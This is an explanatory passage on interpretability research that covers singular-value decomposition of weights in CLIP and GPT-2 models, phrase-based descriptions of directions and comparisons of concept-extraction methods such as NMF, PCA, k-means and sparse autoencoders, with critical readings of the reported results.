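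Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The new idea is combining the two and knowing when to do so. None of the 209 functions McGrath and colleagues used could have represented this plan of several moves, because they describe only features of a position or, at most, the next capture. A longer list could have included functions for plans, but someone would have had to know this plan to write a function for it. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", which is good evidence that they would not have put them on a list.

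It is less clear that each vector stands for a single idea. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit many good plans, and they admit that what the two puzzles have in common isn't obvious.

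The researchers also shaped what the method could find by choosing which two versions of AlphaZero to compare, which layers to search, what counted as a worse continuation and how poorly a student had to play at the start. To interpret the vectors, they built a graph linking each one to labelled concepts, including some from Stockfish. The concept behind these two puzzles had positive links to "space", meaning control of safe squares, and to "recapture".

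## Singular vectors of the weights in CLIP and in language models

The methods described so far find candidate vectors by running inputs through a network, so their results depend partly on the probe dataset. If the dataset has no pictures of rulers, for instance, they are unlikely to find a direction for rulers. An analyst can avoid this dependence by factorising the network's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which are the same for every input. SeFa, an early method of this kind, finds directions in image generators that change properties such as the pose of a generated face.

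In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) factorised the weights of CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a shared latent space. They call their method SITH ("Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads").

### The directions an attention head reads and writes

The image half of CLIP here is a *transformer*, the type of network that most language models use. It cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector of D numbers. One extra vector gathers information about the whole image. Each layer computes changes to these vectors and adds them to the vectors. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix W_p turns the extra vector into the image's position in the shared latent space.

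An *attention head* is a part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position, it gives every vector xⱼ in the stream a weight αⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes the average

z = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

The head then adds zW_VO to the stream at that position. The weights αⱼ depend on the image and determine where the information comes from. The *value-output matrix* W_VO is the same for every image and determines what information the head passes on.

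W_VO is the product of two learned matrices. W_V reduces the D numbers in z to a smaller number, d, and W_O turns these back into D numbers. Inspecting the d numbers one by one wouldn't help much, because nothing nonlinear happens between the two steps. For any invertible matrix R, the matrices W_V R and R⁻¹W_O have the same product as W_V and W_O, so a head could do exactly the same thing with completely different numbers in the middle. The SVD of the product avoids this problem:

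W_VO = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ.

Multiplying z by this sum gives

zW_VO = σ₁(z · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(z · u₂)v₂ + … + σ_d(z · u_d)v_d.

Each term measures how much of the *reading direction* uᵢ is present in z, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and adds that amount of the *writing direction* vᵢ to the stream. Both uᵢ and vᵢ are directions in the latent space, whereas in the SVD of an activation matrix only the u vectors are.

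Suppose D = 2 and d = 1, and let W_V be the column (3, 4) and W_O the row (0, 2). The rows of W_VO are then (0, 6) and (0, 8), and its SVD has a single term with u = (0.6, 0.8), σ = 10 and v = (0, 1). For z = (5, 0), z · u is 3, so the head outputs (0, 30). For z = (4, −3), z · u is 0, so the head outputs (0, 0).

Gentile and colleagues mainly studied OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an openly available version of CLIP. Its image encoder has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and d is 64. They examined the last four layers, which contain 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions.

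### Why a large singular value doesn't mean frequent use

The amount a head writes along vᵢ is the fixed singular value times z · uᵢ, which depends on the image. Suppose a head has two singular values, 10 and 2, and for some image z has a component of 0.1 along u₁ and 3 along u₂. The head then writes 10 × 0.1 = 1 along v₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 along v₂. If most images resemble this one, the second pair of directions matters more, but the weights don't show which images are common.

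Gentile and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a direction's contribution depends on the inputs and the attention weights. In their supplement, however, they treat the five pairs with the largest singular values as a head's primary functions, which the model's weights alone can't justify.

A pair of directions can also be active in every input without affecting a particular decision. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found an example in the language model GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences about a named person that break off after "isn't", so that the next word should be "he" or "she". Two of the writing directions favour words such as "her" and "herself":

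| | Layer 11, head 7 | Layer 10, head 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value σ | 22.07 | 9.15 |
| Mean z · u in "he" sentences | 0.755 | −0.273 |
| Mean z · u in "she" sentences | 0.774 | 0.652 |
| Difference multiplied by σ | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The direction in layer 11 has more than twice the singular value, but the head writes almost the same amount along it in both kinds of sentence, so it can't help the model choose a pronoun. The direction in layer 10 distinguishes the two kinds about 20 times as strongly.

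*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of trained weights with those of random matrices. Before training, the singular values of a network's weights follow a known random distribution, so deviations from it after training can indicate where the network stores information. As the title suggests, an analyst who keeps only the largest singular values may discard some of that information.

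### Describing a vector with phrases

To interpret a writing direction in OpenCLIP, which is a list of 1,024 numbers, Gentile and colleagues pass it through the network's final normalisation and the matrix W_p. This places it in the latent space that images share with phrases. Because images and phrases occupy different regions of this space, the researchers subtract the average image vector from the writing direction and the average phrase vector from every phrase vector. They then look for matching phrases in ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual collection of general knowledge with 1.35 million entries.

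The simplest description would be a list of the most similar phrases, but it can miss part of the meaning. If a vector represents a red apple and the collection contains only "red" and "apple", neither phrase is enough. A standard algorithm called non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit therefore builds the vector from several phrases:

1. Choose the phrase with the largest dot product with the vector.
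2. Find the non-negative weights with which the chosen phrases best add up to the vector.
3. Subtract this weighted sum from the vector, which leaves a remainder r.
4. Choose the phrase with the largest dot product with r, and return to step 2 until there are K phrases.

This can produce lists of unrelated phrases. Gentile and colleagues' version, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), changes the choice in step 4. The score of a candidate phrase c is

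score(c) = r · c + λ × (the average of s · c over the phrases s already chosen).

The first term rewards phrases that explain the remainder, the second rewards phrases that resemble the earlier ones, and λ sets the balance between them. When λ = 0, COMP is the standard algorithm.

Suppose the first phrase is "red background", and the candidates for the next are "telephone" and "scarlet". "Telephone" has a dot product of 0.48 with the remainder and 0 with "red background", while "scarlet" has dot products of 0.36 and 0.5. "Telephone" scores higher when λ = 0. Raising λ to 0.3 puts "scarlet" ahead by 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.51 to 0.48, although it explains less of the remainder.

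These are three of the descriptions that COMP produced with λ = 0.3 and K = 5:

| Layer 23, head 8 | Layer 21, head 11 | Layer 20, head 4 |
|---|---|---|
| pink red (0.31) | ocean beach (0.13) | two girls (0.21) |
| red telephone (0.16) | surf culture (0.12) | doublepack (0.21) |
| red and white factors (0.15) | sandiego (0.11) | two combatants (0.19) |
| scarlet reds (0.15) | catalina island (0.11) | comedy duos (0.17) |
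| red background (0.14) | southern california (0.02) | two credit cards (0.16) |

The numbers in brackets are the phrases' weights. The left vector seems to represent red things and the right one pairs of things, though no single phrase expresses either concept well. The middle vector could represent beaches or southern California, and we can't tell which from the list.

Heads often have a theme. In the last layer, one head deals with colours, another with materials and a third with letters. Larger and smaller versions of CLIP also have a colour head. The pairs within a head are sometimes harder to understand. One pair in the colour head reads yellow and writes blue, and it is unclear why finding yellow would make it add blue. The descriptions of reading directions are also less accurate, because W_p fits the residual stream at the end of the network, and a reading direction applies to an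 earlier state of it.

### How much of the coherence comes from the algorithm

Gentile and colleagues tested the descriptions by measuring the cosine similarity between each vector and its reconstruction from the phrases, and by having the language model GPT-5-mini rate the coherence of each list from 1 to 5. The standard algorithm reconstructed the vectors well but produced less coherent lists, while lists of the most similar phrases were coherent but reconstructed the vectors poorly. The researchers considered COMP the best compromise.

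A high coherence rating for COMP is weak evidence that a vector has a single meaning, because COMP selects phrases partly for their resemblance to each other. If the more accurate description mixes several topics, the vector may well be polysemantic, and COMP's list would not show this. An analyst checking for polysemanticity should also look at the list for λ = 0. Running COMP on random directions would show how coherent its lists are when there is nothing to describe.

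The weights in the lists can't be negative, so a vector and its opposite get different descriptions. Since the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, each list describes just one of two opposite directions. When z · uᵢ is negative, the head writes in the other direction.

Even with 50 phrases, none of the algorithms could reconstruct every vector perfectly. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the remainder is noise without a human meaning, but it could also include concepts that have no name. The remainder seems to matter little for common classification tasks, because replacing the last layer's vectors with their reconstructions hardly changed the accuracy on several datasets. However, this test covered only one of the 24 layers.

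The researchers also checked the phrases against images. They searched CC12M, a large collection of captioned photographs, for the images most similar to each vector, and had a model that accepts images rate how well these matched the phrases. The ratings were consistently high, especially in the last layer. This check is more convincing than the coherence ratings because it could have exposed a list of phrases that was coherent but wrong. However, it again requires a probe dataset, at least for verification.

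### Removing backgrounds from a bird classifier

Once an analyst has described a pair of directions, they can switch it off by setting its singular value to zero. Gentile and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images. The task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, and many of the birds appear against the wrong background. A classifier that relies on the background will mistake a land bird over water for a waterbird. The main measure is therefore *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst.

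GPT-5-mini rated all 4,096 lists from 1 to 5 for how closely they related to "background" or "location", and the researchers switched off every direction rated 3 or higher. They compared the result with random removal and with TextSpan, a method published by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt in 2024. TextSpan runs a large image dataset through CLIP, collects the outputs of each head and matches them with phrases. Because it describes whole heads, the researchers removed whole heads in the TextSpan test.

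| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Background heads removed with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that the descriptions of the network are at least partly accurate. Removing the same number of random directions made the model slightly worse, so the improvement must come from the choice of directions.

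This result is weaker evidence for factorising weights instead of activations. SITH gained 22.7 percentage points, and TextSpan gained 20.1. SITH's finer edits may explain the 2.6-point difference, but the researchers report no margin of error for it. Both methods also relied on knowing that the background is misleading in this dataset.

### Smaller gains in other tasks

The same approach had much less effect on unsafe content. The researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the lists for seven categories, including violence and sexual content, and edited the directions it flagged. They then searched a collection of images and captions in which every unsafe item has a safe counterpart. A search succeeds if the correct safe item is among the first ten results. Safe-CLIP, in the last column, is a version of CLIP that other researchers trained for safety.

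| Query | OpenCLIP | Edited with SITH | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Unsafe text | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

The edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, as Gentile and colleagues emphasise, but the edits can't be the reason, because the unedited OpenCLIP also beats it. On unsafe queries, the edits raised scores by at most 1.5 points, and the model still scored far below Safe-CLIP. The small gain for unsafe text is less surprising, because the edits changed only the image half of the model.

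The editing rule may also have limited the effect. The researchers set the singular value to 0 for directions rated 4 or 5, and to −1 for those rated 3, to push images away from the unsafe content. Setting it to −1 works only if z · uᵢ is positive. If it is negative, the original head already wrote away from the unsafe end of the axis, and the edit makes the head write towards that end.

In another experiment, they strengthened directions whose phrases resembled the class names of a task and weakened the others. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 77.5% for flowers, from 36.6 to 36.9% for aircraft and from 50.1 to 50.9% for textures. These small gains required no labelled images. Random changes lowered accuracy slightly in all three cases.

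Factorising weights can also be used to examine what further training changes. Gentile and colleagues trained CLIP further on flowers, pets or birds, subtracted the old value-output matrices from the new ones, and applied the SVD to the difference. The original singular vectors barely changed. A language model judged most of the singular vectors of the difference to be relevant to the new task, with phrases such as "alpine flowers" describing them after training on flowers. The researchers could have tested whether the language model judges vectors relevant too readily by asking it whether the flower vectors were relevant to birds.

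### Free of data but not of choices

SITH is described as "data-free", which is almost true. The only images it uses to describe a vector are those in CC12M, from which the researchers computed the average image vector. But the analyst still influences the descriptions even without a probe dataset, because someone has to supply the *concept pool*, the fixed list of phrases from which COMP draws them.

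Gentile and colleagues compared four pools:

| Concept pool | Entries | Limitations they mention |
|---|---|---|
| TextSpan's descriptions | 3,498 | Broad descriptions of scenes, no unsafe content |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | Near-synonyms and unsafe content removed |
| WordNet | 153,000 | English only |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 1.35 million | None |

ConceptNet gave the most accurate reconstructions with every algorithm, probably in part because a larger pool offers more combinations to choose from. The researchers also note that they could find the directions for nudity and violence only because ConceptNet contains such terms. With either of the two filtered pools, COMP would have described the same directions in harmless words, and an auditor might have concluded that the network had no such concepts. The problem of the missing user-defined concept remains even with ConceptNet's more than a million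 entries, which could just as easily lack a specialised term from dermatology.

A pool can also add meanings that the network may not have. In a larger version of CLIP, COMP described one writing direction with "evil woman", "female political activists" and "scotswomen", among other phrases. The direction evidently has to do with women, but "evil woman" may appear only because ConceptNet contains it and it lies close to other phrases about women, so the list doesn't show that the network associates women with evil. Similarly, the list for a yellow direction includes "yellow press" and "yellow fever", which doesn't mean that the direction responds to newspapers or diseases.

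In the experiment on birds, the researchers also chose λ, the number of phrases and the rating at which a direction counts as background, and had a language model assign the ratings. Their most important choice was to treat the background as a fault. The weights don't distinguish misleading concepts from useful ones, and the same directions would be essential in a network that sorts photographs by landscape. "Background" was therefore a user-defined concept, even though nobody had to collect examples of it.

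The method also depends on CLIP's text encoder, which maps phrases into the same space as images. Inception-V3 and AlphaZero have nothing comparable. An analyst can still factorise their weights, but has to interpret the resulting directions by looking at inputs, which again requires a probe dataset.

### The origin of the idea in language models

A language model has its own vocabulary of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so an analyst doesn't need to supply a concept pool. The model's last step multiplies a vector from the residual stream by an *unembedding matrix* to compute a score for every token. An analyst can multiply a singular vector by the same matrix to find the highest-scoring tokens.

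Millidge and Black began this line of work at Conjecture with *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable* (2022). They factorised the value-output matrices and MLP weights of GPT-2 models. An MLP is the other main part of a transformer layer, alongside attention, and consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

In one head of GPT-2 Medium, separate vectors had top tokens related to writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Millidge and Black estimate that in the later layers, 70 to 80% of the first 50 vectors are highly interpretable. They also labelled 960 directions in the MLPs by hand, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth, and most directions in the earliest layers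 were not interpretable. When they applied the method to random matrices, no themes appeared, so the readout alone can't produce the themes.

The vector with the largest singular value was usually one of the least informative, because its top tokens were the most or least frequent ones. The first singular vector of uncentred activations has a similar weakness, because it tends to represent what all inputs have in common. In a comment on the post, researchers who had factorised the weights of an image classifier describe the same pattern. Their first direction tended to represent a fur-like texture that many classes share.

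Millidge and Black read both ends of each axis, which COMP doesn't do. In one head, the two ends of an axis represented fire and ice. When they removed the fire direction from the weights, the model became much less likely to complete a suitable sentence with "fire". Removing a direction for ice made "fire" more likely. However, removing one direction from one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, probably because many layers contribute to the same word.

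Readable word lists also don't prove that a direction does something meaningful in the model. Another commenter points out that the SVD of a table of word counts, with one row per word and one column per document, gives readable themes too. Words about fire occur in the same documents, so a model could pick up this association without using it for anything more complicated. The experiment that removed the fire direction is better evidence because it shows an effect on the model's predictions.

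The labels were also uncertain. With GPT-3's labels, the share of interpretable directions stayed about the same over the first 30 vectors, whereas the hand labels had shown a decline. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency.

### Masks for single directions

Ahmad and colleagues tested which directions GPT-2 Small needs for a given task. They factorised the value-output matrices, both matrices of each MLP, and the *query-key matrices*, which determine the attention weights. They then gave every direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to minimise

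KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ × (the sum of the masks).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the masked model's probabilities differ from the original ones. The second term pushes the masks towards zero. In most matrices, a mask of zero replaces a direction's signal with the signal from an altered sentence whose correct answer is different.

| Task | Directions masked out | Accuracy before and after | Exact match |
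|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 91% | 79% → 70% | 77% |
| Complete a year later than the given one | 95% | – | 33% |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 97% | 77% → 75% | 86% |

The pronoun result supports the idea that the model relies mostly on a few directions. The researchers' conclusion that masking has minimal impact is too strong for the other tasks, since accuracy on the names fell by nine points and the exact match for the years was only 33%. However, many different years are correct answers, so the masked model may often have given another valid one.

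The trained masks reproduced the predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values. This confirms that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how important its direction is for a task. But the analyst needs data again to train the masks. Someone chose the three tasks and supplied between 1,000 and 2,000 training sentences for each, along with the altered versions. The researchers note that the directions they find depend heavily on the dataset.

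They also tested whether the pronoun directions affect which pronoun the model predicts. In sentences that call for "he", they replaced the value of z · u for each of these directions with its average in sentences that call for "she", and vice versa. This changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". When they multiplied the change by five, every prediction flipped.

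Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions control the choice of pronoun. The result with amplification shows that they can control it, but the result without amplification is more informative about how the model normally works. It suggests that other parts of the network contribute a lot to the prediction "she".

### Faster and finer factorisations

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, study the MLP weights of the GPT-2 family. They treat one vector in each singular pair as a detector that responds to a pattern and the other as an effector that changes the output. They measure how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction, and report that this identifies the dominant pairs orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a sparse autoencoder or a similar network. The speed is useful for large models but doesn't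 make the pairs easier to interpret. An MLP also applies a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so a pair from one matrix describes only the computation before or after that function.

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) split each weight matrix into blocks of columns and factorised each block separately. They applied this to seven matrices in each of the 26 layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B. To test a writing direction, they ran Wikipedia text through the model and measured the average share of a layer's output that lay along it, compared with a random direction. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, the average was 0.122 for directions from blocks and 0.015 for directions from the whole matrix.

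This comparison is unfair to the ordinary SVD. With the default settings, this matrix has 18 blocks, so taking the two strongest directions from each gives 36. The SVD of the whole matrix returns perpendicular directions, whose shares can't add up to more than 1, so the average over 36 of them can't exceed 0.028. The shares of the directions from blocks add up to about 36 × 0.122 = 4.4, which is possible only if many of them are similar. Much of their advantage may therefore come from finding the same strong direction repeatedly. Manvi and Tajreen also find that additional directions per block are mostly redundant.

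They also report that all 182 matrices passed their tests, but the procedure made this likely. The program tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. Two of the seven kinds of matrix failed in their original form, so the researchers replaced them with versions computed partly from the model's activations on the text. They don't claim that people can interpret the directions, since a direction can account for a large share of the output without matching a readable concept.

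Another way to avoid the restriction to perpendicular directions is to learn the components of the weights. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* presents a method called VPD, which looks for components by testing the effect of removing parts of the weights. Goodfire's researchers used it to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and they describe many of the resulting components as highly interpretable. VPD lacks the main convenience of the SVD, which needs no training and always returns the same singular values for the same matrix.

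## The same activations split by different methods

ACE, SITH, and the method of Graziani and colleagues ran on different networks or data, so we can't tell from their results whether SVD splits activations better than other methods. Several studies have compared different methods on the same activations.

### One formula with four constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main discovery methods solve versions of one problem. With the activations as the columns of a matrix Φ, each method approximates Φ by a product:

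Φ ≈ CZ.

The k columns of C are the concept vectors c₁, …, c_k, and each column of Z holds the coefficients of one input:

φ(xᵢ) ≈ Z₁ᵢc₁ + Z₂ᵢc₂ + … + Z_kᵢc_k.

All the methods try to make the squared error ‖Φ − CZ‖² small. They differ in which matrices C and Z they allow.

| Method | Constraint | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each input has one coefficient of 1, and the rest are 0 | They are exclusive: an input has only one |
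| SVD, or PCA after centring | The concept vectors are perpendicular and have length one | They are orthogonal |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | C and Z have no negative entries | They are additive: they never cancel each other |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes Z, and few coefficients per input are nonzero | They are sparse: an input contains few of them |

McGrath and colleagues applied NMF to AlphaZero. The usual algorithms for NMF start from a guess and improve C and Z in turn. For layers with negative activations, researchers can use semi-NMF, which requires only the coefficients to be non-negative.

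An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* computes the coefficients, and the *decoder* rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(Wφ(x) + b) and φ(x) ≈ Cz + b′.

Training adjusts W, C, b and b′ to minimise the squared error plus λ(z₁ + … + z_k), a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. A *TopK* SAE instead keeps only the K largest coefficients. The dictionary C usually has many more vectors than the layer has neurons, so it can represent features in superposition, which the SVD cannot do.

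The constraints matter even in the example with two concepts. Take an image of concept A with activation (1, 0), an image of concept B with (0.6, 0.8), and a new image that contains both, with (1.6, 0.8). If we ask for two concept vectors, the best solutions are:

| Method | Concept vectors | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | (0.8, 0.4) and (1.6, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| SVD | (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89) | 0 |
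| NMF | (1, 0) and any direction between (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| As few nonzero coefficients as possible, none negative | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

k-means groups the first two images because they are slightly closer to each other than to the third. Its two centres then point in the same direction. NMF finds A but leaves B partly open, and only the sparse solution determines both. With a third vector, however, the sparsest solution gives the combination of A and B a vector of its own, because every image then needs just one coefficient. A large dictionary can therefore present a common combination as a single concept.

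### Matching a region to a concept

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their framework, ICE, explains one class at a time, as ACE does, but replaces the image segments with the activations at each location of a late layer's grid. They applied k-means, PCA and NMF to these activations.

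To measure fidelity, they fed the approximation CZ into the rest of the network and compared the output with the original. They did this for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA reproduced the output best and k-means worst. NMF was close to PCA, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew.

A different method did best in the human study. The 157 participants saw photographs, each with one region highlighted, and chose which of five concepts the region belonged to. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

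| Network | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did significantly better than PCA on all three networks, but significantly better than k-means only on Inception-V3. This test was harder than the intruder test Graziani and colleagues used, because all five concepts came from the same class, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the class.

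Participants' confidence was a poor measure of their understanding. On the first network, those who saw PCA concepts were right about half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, but both groups reported about 78% confidence.

Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, which probably helped PCA most because its scores were closest to that level. But they illustrated each concept with the images that scored highest on it, so participants saw only one end of each PCA axis. They also didn't cluster the images along each component, whereas Graziani and colleagues do this with singular vectors. The study is therefore evidence against reading raw components as concepts, but it provides less evidence about the vectors that remain after clustering.

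### Why the best reconstruction can be hard to read

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no product of k concept vectors and their coefficients has a smaller squared error than the first k terms of the SVD. k-means and NMF also produce such products, so they can at best match the SVD's error. Because this holds for any set of activations, the SVD having the lowest reconstruction error is not evidence that its directions are concepts.

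The error also doesn't determine the concept vectors. For any invertible matrix R,

CZ = (CR)(R⁻¹Z),

so the vectors in CR reconstruct the activations exactly as well as those in C. In the example, three methods have an error of zero but return different vectors. A small error can identify the space that the concept vectors span, but the constraint has to select the vectors within it.

With perpendicular vectors, some coefficients usually have to be negative. For instance, the activation of concept B is 0.89u₁ − 0.45u₂. To understand B, a person would have to picture what the images along u₁ have in common, then take away something shown in the images along u₂. NMF only adds parts, which is easier to picture.

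Fel and colleagues point out another problem that centring can cause. If every image of a dog shows its head, the head contributes little to the variance among those images, so PCA may miss it.

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
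| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0% | 95% | 44% |
| Change between subsets of the data | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance of reconstructions from real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA has the lowest error, but it uses every vector for every input, and its vectors change most when the images change. Its reconstructions are also the least realistic, partly because they can contain negative values that a ReLU never produces. The researchers prefer NMF as a compromise. Based on the same table, an analyst who cares most about stability could reasonably choose k-means.

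### Known object classes in DINOv3

These comparisons are several years old and don't include SAEs. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs and three older methods to the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. The activations came from patches of ImageNet images. They then used the object labels in ADE20K to check whether any single vector responded to a given class, such as "person" or "toilet".

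| Method | Active vectors per patch | Unexplained variance | Mean average precision | Classes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 50.8% | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 28.8% | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 29.8% | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Standard SAE | 379 | 16.6% | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 20.7% | 0.389 | 57.6% |

A class counts as found if the average precision of its best vector is at least 0.3. The last row shows results for a TopK SAE also trained to reconstruct activations from only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages general concepts to come first.

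Beattie and colleagues consider k-means and PCA competitive on reconstruction, given how many vectors each method uses. For example, k-means explains about half of the variance with one vector per patch. But both methods are much worse than the SAEs at finding known classes. The best cluster for "person" responded to roads, and the best PCA component covered people only partly.

K-means did better than the standard SAE on one measure, the share of a vector's 16 highest-scoring patches that showed the right class (79.5% compared with 74.8%). A cluster can contain very similar patches and still miss most of the object, so a person who judges a concept by its top images may think it matches a class much better than it does.

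The SAEs have an advantage over PCA in this comparison because they offer 16,384 candidate vectors for each class, while PCA offers 256. Comparing PCA with a 256-vector SAE would be fairer. But the number of candidates can't fully explain the difference in results, since k-means also had 16,384 clusters and found the fewest classes. The researchers also used ADE20K's training labels to choose the best layer and settings for each method, so a user without labels might get worse results.

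A test based only on known classes can't measure whether a method finds useful concepts that nobody has labelled. The researchers came closer to discovering such concepts with photographs of butterflies from two species that mimic each other. They ranked the SAE's vectors by how well they separated each pair of lookalike subspecies, and a specialist examined the top five. For all three pairs, the top vector matched a known trait, such as the position of a red patch on the forewing, and 60 to 100% of the top five vectors matched known traits. The ranking required subspecies labels but no list of traits. The researchers describe the result as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

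The best layer also differed between studies. Fel and colleagues found that the last layer gave the best decompositions in ResNet50, but in DINOv3 the butterfly traits were clearer in layer 22 than in the last layer, 24.

### Concepts that preserve the classifier's output

A method can reconstruct activations well and still lose the detail a prediction depends on. Suppose an activation is (10, 0.2), and a classifier with two classes computes its score as 20a₂ − 2. The score is 2, which gives a probability of 88%. The approximation (10, 0) has an error of only 0.2, but it changes the score to −2 and the probability to 12%. The approximation (9, 0.2) has five times the error but leaves the prediction unchanged.

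FACE, the method that Bhusal and colleagues compared with ACE, addresses this by adding a second term to NMF:

½‖Φ − CZ‖² + λ KL(ψ(Φ) ‖ ψ(CZ)).

Here ψ is the downstream predictor, including the step that turns scores into probabilities. The second term, weighted by λ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions from the real activations and those from CZ. The researchers tested FACE against ICE and CRAFT, another method that uses NMF, with 25 concepts per class. These are the results for a ResNet-34 and ten ImageNet classes:

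| Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Divergence of predictions (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Adding the top concepts back (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Removing the top concepts (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |

FACE has the largest reconstruction error but preserves the predictions best. Its lower divergence is unsurprising, since FACE minimises it directly. The removal test is more informative, and accuracy falls faster when the researchers remove FACE's top concepts. For the class "train" in another dataset, CRAFT's reconstructions kept only 40% of the correct predictions, while FACE's kept all of them.

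Bhusal and colleagues also prove that a small divergence limits how far the predictions can change, but the limit is loose at the values they measured. With an average divergence of 0.22, the theorem allows up to 33% of the probability to move between classes on average.

The added term depends only on the product CZ, so it doesn't help choose between sets of concept vectors that give the same product. FACE can ensure that the concepts together keep the information the classifier needs, but it still relies on the non-negative constraint to separate them.

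Faithful concepts may also differ from what people expect. For a classifier of hair colour and hats, CRAFT highlighted the hair in pictures labelled "gray hair", while FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the face. Photographs of young people with grey hair would help to test this. The researchers did no human study, so it is unclear whether people understand FACE's concepts as well as those from ordinary NMF.

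### Whether two runs find the same concepts

Applying the SVD twice to the same matrix gives the same result, apart from the signs of the vectors and the choice of directions when singular values tie, so others can easily check the analysis. The result can still change when the images change, as PCA's poor stability in the benchmark by Fel and colleagues shows. If their measure treated a vector and its opposite as different, arbitrary signs would account for some of that instability.

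SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 vectors on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in their starting weights shared 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than standard SAEs did, even though they often score better on other measures. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the latent space, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

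Features that appear in one run but not another seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In a synthetic test, however, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace even when they divided it into different directions, as the SVD can when singular values are equal.

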